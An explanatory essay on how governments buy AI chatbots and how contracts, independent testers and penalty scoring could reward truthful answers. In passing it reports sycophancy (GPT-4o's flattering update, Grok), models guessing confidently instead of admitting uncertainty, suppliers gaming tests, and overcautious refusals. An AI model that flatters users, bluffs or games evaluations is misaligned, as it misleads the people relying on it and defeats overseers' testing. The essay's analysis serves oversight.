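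The best opportunity to reward accuracy is in footnote 12, which lets agencies use the disclosures to compare bids if the invitation to bid includes relevant evaluation factors. For example, the veterans' agency could announce that accuracy on benefits questions would count for 30% of each bid's score, and then choose a more accurate model over a cheaper one, though the memo doesn't require it to.

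The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It exempts national security systems and models under free, open-source licences, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to both. Agencies can also choose whether to apply the requirements to models they build themselves. An agency's own model could therefore face lighter rules than a company's, even though the agency may have its own reasons to slant the answers.

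### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, so its terms affect much of the government. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

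According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy when it answers factual questions. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty, though the wording leaves unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough there too. Because this standard applies to the contractor's efforts rather than the results, a model that gets one answer in five wrong could comply if its developer had made reasonable efforts to improve its accuracy.

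The government's right to run its own automated tests for truthfulness is more promising. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that agencies can test the system as deployed and configured for their users. This matters because an agency's setup can change a model's behaviour, and a contractor might otherwise show testers a better version than the one its customers get. But agencies don't have to use this right, and they will learn how accurate a model is only if somebody writes good questions, works out the right answers and runs the test.

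Contractors must also notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that makes a model's answers less truthful. This covers changes to a model that keeps the same name, such as the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April, so under this clause it could have waited until 4 May to tell a government customer. A contractor that doesn't test for flattery may never identify such a change.

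Agencies get more time when a contractor replaces a model. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. An agency can ask both models the same questions and check whether the new one does worse. Zava warns that this period only delays the switch unless the buyer runs its own tests.

The government can suspend use of a model at any time. Suspension protects users from further bad answers, but how much the contractor loses depends on how it is paid. A company that charges for each use loses income immediately, while one that has already collected a flat annual fee may lose nothing until renewal.

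### What changed from the drafts, and why companies objected

GSA published its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a revised draft in June. The table compares the March draft with the clause now in force.

| Subject | March draft | Clause in force |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy |
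| Ideology | No favouring of "ideological dogmas" or encoding of partisan judgments | No such ban, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Other companies' models | Contractor responsible for the other company's compliance | Contractor must use "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Contractor liable for reasonable costs if it broke the two principles | Contractor's liability capped at 25% of the order |

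Some of these changes came in stages. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft already capped the cost of removing a system and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) reports that the June draft still covered encoded judgments.

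The March draft would also have required contractors to supply, on request, documents on known biases, including those arising from advertising, endorsements and other commercial considerations. An agency could have used this requirement to ask whether a chatbot favoured a sponsor's products.

Companies objected mainly to being responsible for models they don't control. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, urged GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) similarly objects that contractors can't guarantee the neutrality of a model they only operate. Nvidia worried that developers who publish models for anyone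 to use couldn't meet the obligations, since they may have no contract with the government and never see its data. Agencies might then lose access to those models. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to limit the principles to commercially reasonable efforts.

A consultancy that builds a benefits chatbot on OpenAI's model can change the chatbot's instructions and documents, but it can't retrain the model. Yet if nobody is responsible for the model, the agency has no one to turn to when the answers are wrong. The consultancy could at least take responsibility for the finished chatbot's accuracy, since it can measure that and switch to a better model.

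Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* also raised concerns about the tests, pointing out that the March draft gave no standard for "ideological content" and let the government keep its test questions secret. Under the June draft, the government would have disclosed the questions only if it cited bias as a reason for acting against a contractor, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

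Keeping test questions secret makes sense when they test factual accuracy, because a developer who saw them could train the model on the answers. Secrecy is much harder to defend in a test of ideology, because a contractor can't dispute a verdict of "ideological" without knowing which answers counted against it and why.

### Energy and defence

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a May letter to its contracting officers, comes closer to measuring accuracy. Officers should include minimum accuracy thresholds when they invite bids, and AI systems must undergo accuracy tests before the department uses them. The letter gives no figure, so one office could require 99% and another 80% for similar work.

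If the department tells a contractor that its system repeatedly gives inaccurate answers, the contractor must take reasonable steps to correct them at no extra cost. If the contractor doesn't fix a material failure in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system and record the failure in the contractor's past-performance evaluation. Agencies look at these evaluations when they award later contracts, so a bad one could cost the contractor more than the withheld payment. The contractor must also give advance notice of changes likely to affect factuality.

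The letter still relies heavily on contractors to check their own systems. They must confirm compliance once a year, and the department gets a summary if it requests one. The letter's contract clause also defines truth-seeking as producing accurate output "with documented limitations". A manual warning that the system is unreliable on chemical safety might satisfy that wording, even if the system sounded certain when asked about chemicals. The letter doesn't yet cover the management contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories.

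These terms can punish a supplier for falling below a threshold, but they don't reward one for exceeding it. With a threshold of 90%, a model that is right 91% of the time earns its supplier the same payment as one that is right 99% of the time. (Better payment designs are possible.)

The Pentagon followed with its own guidance in October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates for the department's buyers, which deal mostly with paperwork. They help an office choose which disclosures it needs, list the documents for bidders to supply, and provide wording for the contract. The two principles are mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the templates to the risk of what it is buying.

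In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had gone further, ordering the creation of benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and their use as "a primary procurement criterion", according to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Test scores would then have helped decide which companies won contracts. A critic of the plan asked what objectivity would mean in assessing an adversary's intentions. That is a good question, because testers can check a model's answer about a missile's range, but they have no answer key for what a rival government is planning.

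### The dispute over neutrality

Supporters of the neutrality principle argue that developers shouldn't build their own politics into a tool that officials use and taxpayers fund. The executive order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. This was a failure of accuracy caused by a developer's decisions about how the model should behave. Making developers disclose their standing instructions would help outsiders find similar decisions, whichever political side they favoured.

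Critics reply that the government will decide what counts as ideology. The only example of a dogma named in the executive order is "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The budget office left out that example when it restated the principle in M-26-04. GSA put it back in its March draft, but the final clause drops the whole ban. Baker Botts warned that the March wording might have applied to companies that test their systems for bias against demographic groups, as some state laws increasingly require.

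Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, welcomed the change and called the earlier requirement unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still objected to tests for "unsolicited ideological content", because people disagree about what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an administration with a political agenda could interpret even "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly, but considered the final version much less open to abuse than the drafts.

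The two principles can also conflict. Suppose someone asks whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Courts and recounts found no evidence that it did, so a truthful model should answer no. But the Energy Department's clause forbids a model to put a political viewpoint at a disadvantage by default, and that answer does so. The officials who would choose between the principles work for a president who maintains that the election was stolen. This is political capture through purchasing, and it could work without any threat if a company trained its model to be vague on such subjects.

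The prompt-pair test, a common test of neutrality, doesn't solve this problem. The evaluator gives a model two matching requests, such as to criticise a Republican tax plan and to criticise a Democratic one, and compares the answers. This can reveal that the model is harsher to one party or refuses to criticise the other. But if one plan's figures add up and the other's don't, a truthful model should treat them differently.

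The neutrality principle bars developers only from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgments, so it doesn't cover sycophancy that a model picks up by accident in preference training. The truth-seeking principle does cover it, but neither M-26-04 nor the Energy Department's letter mentions sycophancy, and a truthfulness test of neutral questions would miss it.

### Britain and the European Union

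Public buyers in the European Union can use model contract clauses that a group supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who receives benefits. The parties use an annex to record the system's levels of accuracy and how to measure them. An agency can prove much more easily that a system missed a written figure than that a company's efforts were unreasonable. But the clauses are voluntary, the figure can be low, and a chatbot that only answers general questions would usually not count as high-risk.

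British guidance is looser. A government policy note, PPN 017, helps buyers find out whether companies have used AI to write their bids or plan to use it in delivering a service, but it sets no test of accuracy. The Procurement Act 2023, a general purchasing law, may be more useful. It requires buyers to set at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million, and to publish an assessment of the supplier against them at least once a year. A department could make accuracy one of these indicators, and other departments could consult the published result before buying the same product.

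Neither the EU clauses nor the British note has a counterpart to the American principle on ideology. Officials therefore have fewer grounds for pressing a supplier about political answers, but buyers also have less help in finding a slant that a developer has built in.

### Has any contract depended on truthfulness?

No government appears to have ended, refused or repriced an AI contract under these rules because a model's answers were untruthful. The most prominent break with a supplier came in early 2026, when federal agencies received orders to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute with the Defense Department. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* explains that the dispute was about what the military could use the models for, not whether their answers were true.

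In 2025, GSA dropped plans to offer Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it praised Hitler, according to a Wired report relayed in *US government agency drops Grok after MechaHitler backlash, report says*. GSA later tested a newer version, Grok 4. Its safety team decided that the model met the agency's guidelines, and GSA agreed a deal with xAI, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency approves families of models when they pass its tests. Even before M-26-04, then, GSA could test models before buying them, although offensive answers, not inaccurate ones, seem to have caused the delay.

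The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that GSA considered Grok too sycophantic and too easy to manipulate, as Futurism recounts. The Pentagon approved it for classified work anyway, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. xAI had agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, according to a copy of the Journal's report in the AI Incident Database. In this purchase, the Pentagon apparently gave more weight to xAI's willingness to accept its terms than to Grok's sycophancy.

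This is only a partial test of the rules, because the officials who criticised Grok were anonymous and M-26-04 doesn't apply to national security systems. Public Citizen argues that Grok fails the government's accuracy and neutrality standards for ordinary purchases too. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation calls Grok a direct test of whether the principles have any force, though its evidence is largely sexualised images rather than false answers.

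Prices haven't reflected accuracy either. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1, and xAI charged 42 cents. Some government workers told Wired that the $1 fee "amounts to a gift from a tech company". Withholding a $1 payment doesn't threaten a company, and at that price GSA's 25% cap on the cost of removing a failed system would be 25 cents. The companies made these temporary offers hoping for larger sales later, so a bad performance record would have worried them far more than a lost payment.

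## How a buyer could pay for accuracy

A government can pay more for a truthful chatbot only if someone with no reason to please the supplier measures its truthfulness. The best evidence on how to arrange this comes from pollution audits in western India, where researchers changed who hired the auditors and how they earned their fees.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factory normally chooses the auditor and pays the fee, much as a borrower does with a credit rating agency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it and left the rest with the old one.

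Many auditors under the old arrangement probably weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking the full set of samples at a typical plant would have cost about 40,000. Auditors reported boiler dust above the legal limit at only 7% of plants, while independent rechecks found it above the limit at 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

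The new arrangement made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

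False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Correcting for the roughly three in ten plants that submitted no report in a given year reduces the fall to 19 points. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more violations at the plants with the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme.

The plants then polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 0.11 to 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped a few extreme readings. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power over 70% of the time when a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over.

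The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with auditors.

### From factories to chatbots

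When a government buys AI, the supplier is like the factory and the chatbot's tester is like the auditor. Random assignment and central payment should carry over easily, because any competent tester can question any chatbot. A central body could assign testers much as the US Senate's abandoned board would have assigned credit rating agencies. Rechecks would be easier than in Gujarat because another grader can mark the same saved answer at any time, whereas a factory's emissions can change before the second visit.

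Paying chatbot testers for accuracy is harder than paying pollution auditors for it. The auditors and the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys with the same technology, while two people grading a chatbot's answer can agree because they share a mistake. A tester's bonus should therefore depend on agreement with specialists from a different organisation. The supplier's income also has to depend on the test results, since the factories in Gujarat cut pollution mainly where bad results would have been very costly to them.

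### Writing the questions

Suppose an agency wants a chatbot to answer veterans' questions about benefits, and expects to pay $1 million a year. (The figures and rules in this example are invented.) The agency should start with a random sample of questions that veterans have asked its staff, with personal details removed. The sample will include vague and incomplete questions. The agency can add some rarer questions on which a mistake would be serious.

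Two specialists should answer each question independently, citing the law or the evidence, and then settle any differences. They should also list the facts that an answer mustn't leave out, so that a grader can mark a half-truth as wrong. If a question lacks a fact needed to answer it, the chatbot should get the point for asking for that fact.

Someone has to check these model answers before every round, because rules change. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

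The agency should keep its questions secret until the tester has used them, so that suppliers can't train on the answers. The tester should also ask them through ordinary accounts, mixed in with real users' questions. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could have switched on their pollution controls for the day.

The supplier may have a record of any question the tester has asked, so the agency should write new questions for the next round. It can then publish the old ones with the answers and marks, so that the supplier can challenge mistakes. Full Fact also publishes its questions, which helps readers check its work, but reusing published questions would be risky if a supplier's fee depended on the score.

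The tester should ask each question in three ways. Suppose veterans must claim a benefit within 12 months. In the first, neutral version, the user asks whether they can still claim after 14 months. In the second, the user adds, "A friend says the limit is two years, so I should be fine." In the third, the user instead adds that they think the deadline has passed, which is correct. A chatbot that answers the neutral version correctly but agrees with the friend in the second is being sycophantic. The third version would reveal a chatbot that had merely learned to contradict people.

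### Making wrong guesses costly

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A chatbot with a 10% chance of being right can therefore only gain by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is an important reason AI models state falsehoods so confidently. If two models know the same amount but only one admits when it is unsure, the one that guesses will score higher, and developers who choose versions by test score will tend to choose it.

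The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, examines ten widely used tests and finds that only one gives any credit for "I don't know". It also reports that a leading model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" doesn't measure how much guessing the scoring causes. It also shows that models trained to predict text would make some errors even if the text contained none, especially about facts that appear in it only once. But its argument that ordinary scoring rewards guessing is sound, and adding one test that penalises wrong answers may not be enough. Artificial Analysis already runs such a test, and some leading models still guess on about half the questions they can't answer correctly.

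Suppose the agency gives one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and takes away three for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3.

The expected score is above zero only when p is more than 75%. At 60% confidence, the chatbot would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while at 90% it would gain 0.6. With no penalty for wrong answers, the expected score is p, so even a wild guess would raise its score on average.

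To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of one, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of nine. (The paper lists a penalty of two for 75%, but its own formula gives three.)

The table compares two chatbots with the same knowledge on 1,000 questions. Both have a 95% chance of being right on each of 700 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 300. One answers every question, and the other says "I don't know" to the 300 harder ones.

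| Chatbot | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Points with no penalty | Points with a penalty of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 785 | 215 | 0 | 785 | 140 |
| Admits when unsure | 665 | 35 | 300 | 665 | 560 |

Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on how people use the model. An agency buying a chatbot for one purpose can estimate that harm. Suppose a correct answer saves the agency an $8 phone call, "I don't know" saves nothing because the veteran calls anyway, and a wrong answer costs $24 to fix, including the veteran's losses. The penalty for a wrong answer should then be three times the credit for a correct one, or nine times if a wrong answer cost $72.

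Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model the confidence threshold during the test. The agency should give the model the same instruction when it serves real users, or it might guess more often than it did in the test. The tester can also vary the threshold. A well-calibrated model should answer fewer questions and make fewer mistakes when the threshold rises from 75% to 90%.

This scoring also penalizes sycophancy. A chatbot that abandons a correct answer to agree with the veteran's friend goes from one point to minus three, while one that becomes unsure goes to zero. But the scoring doesn't distinguish a chatbot that is 76% sure from one that is 99% sure. The Brier score would, if the chatbot stated its probabilities, but many people asking about a benefit would rather have a plain answer.

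### Tying the fee to the score

The chatbot that admits when it is unsure scores an average of 0.56 points per question, and the one that always answers scores 0.14. The agency could pay the supplier a fixed $800,000 a year plus a bonus of up to $200,000 based on this average. The supplier would get no bonus at 0.5 or below, the full bonus at 0.9 or above, and a proportionate amount in between.

Each extra 0.01 is then worth $5,000. The more cautious chatbot earns its supplier a $30,000 bonus, and the other earns nothing. If engineers changed ten of the cautious chatbot's 35 wrong answers to "I don't know", its score would rise by 0.03 and its supplier would earn another $15,000.

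A supplier therefore has a reason to keep improving after it passes the minimum, which the Energy Department's accuracy thresholds don't provide. If the agency paid the whole bonus at a single passing mark, a supplier just below that mark would have nothing more to lose from wrong answers and might let the chatbot guess in the hope of passing by luck. The sliding bonus greatly reduces this incentive, though some remains near 0.5. The agency should also be able to end the contract if the score stays below 0.5.

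Running the test before choosing a supplier would let companies compete on accuracy, as US rules already allow.

A bonus of $200,000 is unlikely to persuade a leading AI company to retrain its model. It could matter more to a contractor that builds chatbots on other companies' models, because the contractor can switch to a better one. Many agencies would probably have to use similar scoring to influence how models are trained. An agency that pays $1 for its chatbot would have to offer the bonus on top of that.

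### What could go wrong

A provider may train its model for the test. Some of this is welcome, because the agency wants a model that gets benefits questions right, but it becomes a problem when the model learns the answers to particular questions without getting better at the subject. Writing new questions prevents this but takes specialists' time. If two specialists each spend 20 minutes on every question, 1,000 questions a year take about 670 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs about $40,000, which is reasonable for a $1 million contract but not for a $50,000 one. Smaller agencies could share questions.

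An AI grader would reduce the cost of marking, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept a confident wrong answer, so people would still have to check a random sample.

The fewer questions the buyer asks, the more the bonus depends on chance. With 1,000 questions, chance could easily move the more cautious chatbot's score from 0.56 to anywhere between 0.51 and 0.61, and its bonus to anywhere between about $5,000 and $55,000. With 100 questions, the bonus could be anything from zero to about $110,000. Asking each question in three ways helps less than writing three times as many questions, because a chatbot that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too.

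Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many questions, which would add about $120,000 a year. The agency could instead average the scores over several years, but then the supplier would wait longer to be rewarded for an improvement.

Paying a provider for its score on an accuracy test may lead it to neglect what the test doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer might sensibly pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well. A worker who earns a bonus for only one of several tasks may neglect the others.

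Suppose a supplier has ten engineers, who can each work on making answers accurate or making them clear. Veterans need both, so let the chatbot's value be the number of engineers working on accuracy multiplied by the number working on clarity. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If the supplier responds to a bonus for accuracy by moving four engineers from clarity to accuracy, the value falls to 9 × 1 = 9. Even if the bonus pays for four more engineers and they all work on accuracy, the value is only 13 × 1 = 13.

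The bonus can do damage by rewarding answers that are accurate but too unclear to be useful. The agency can limit this risk by keeping most of the fee fixed and having graders score clarity as well. These measures weaken the incentive for accuracy and make grading slower. Asking users how satisfied they are would be cheaper, but it would bring back the incentive to flatter them.

A supplier worried about complaints might still make its chatbot too cautious. A chatbot that always says "I don't know" wouldn't earn a bonus, but its score of zero would beat that of a chatbot that is often wrong. The agency could deduct 0.4 points whenever the chatbot declines a question it had enough information to answer. The chatbot would then score better on average by answering whenever it is more than 65% confident, instead of 75%, so users would get more answers but also more mistakes.

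Some questions have no agreed answer, such as whether a foreign leader is a dictator. Paying for "correct" answers to them would reward suppliers for repeating officials' opinions. The agency can leave such questions out of the paid score, but suppliers would then have no financial incentive to be truthful on some of the subjects where political pressure is most likely. An outside organisation could test suppliers' systems on those subjects and publish the results.

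Officials might also call a question disputed because they dislike the answer. For example, some might say it is disputed whether fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. Someone outside the agency should therefore decide which questions to leave out.

Officials who chose a chatbot may hope for a high score that makes them look good, while those managing the budget may prefer a low one that saves money. A tester who wants more work from the agency could try to please either group. As in Gujarat, an outside body could assign and pay the testers and have another organisation recheck some of their grades.

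Independence costs money. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly double what plants had typically paid. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from lower pollution, but these figures rest on strong assumptions. The benefits of a more truthful chatbot would probably be even harder to price.

### Public broadcasters as testers

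Public broadcasters have already tested AI assistants on a large scale. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), presents a study by 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC.

In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 news questions from real audiences to the free versions of four assistants. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, unwarranted opinion and whether they separated opinion from fact. The table shows the share of answers with a significant problem, as reported by BBC/EBU.

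| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of answers had a significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems, at 20%. The 45% figure alone would therefore mislead a buyer that cared mainly about correct facts.

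The assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. Among the answers the BBC tested, the share with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the first study. The lower refusal rate could mean they had become more capable, but they still made so many errors that they were probably still answering too readily.

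Disputed questions were often difficult, but so was a factual question whose answer kept changing. Leaving sourcing aside, 40% of answers about whether Viktor Orbán was a dictator had a significant problem, as did 47% of answers about the death toll from an earthquake in Myanmar. The figure was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An agency would therefore need up-to-date reference answers even if it excluded every political dispute.

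The broadcasters had a stake in the results. AI assistants use their journalism and may draw away their audiences, and the report recommends that regulators consider making public broadcasters' content more prominent. The testers also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do.

Many of the errors are still easy to verify. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini's answer relied on a satirical radio segment without labelling it as satire. The answer linked to a British newspaper's video, which contained none of the information in the answer. If payment depended on grades like these, an organisation with no stake in the news business should recheck a random sample.

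A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists sycophancy, refusing legitimate news questions and an overconfident tone among the errors to look for. Government buyers could adapt it for their own graders.

The EBU was still citing the October 2025 results in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies on the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The companies have released new models since the broadcasters ran their tests, so the results are a poor guide to today's assistants. An agency that paid a bonus each year would need a smaller test it could repeat every few months.
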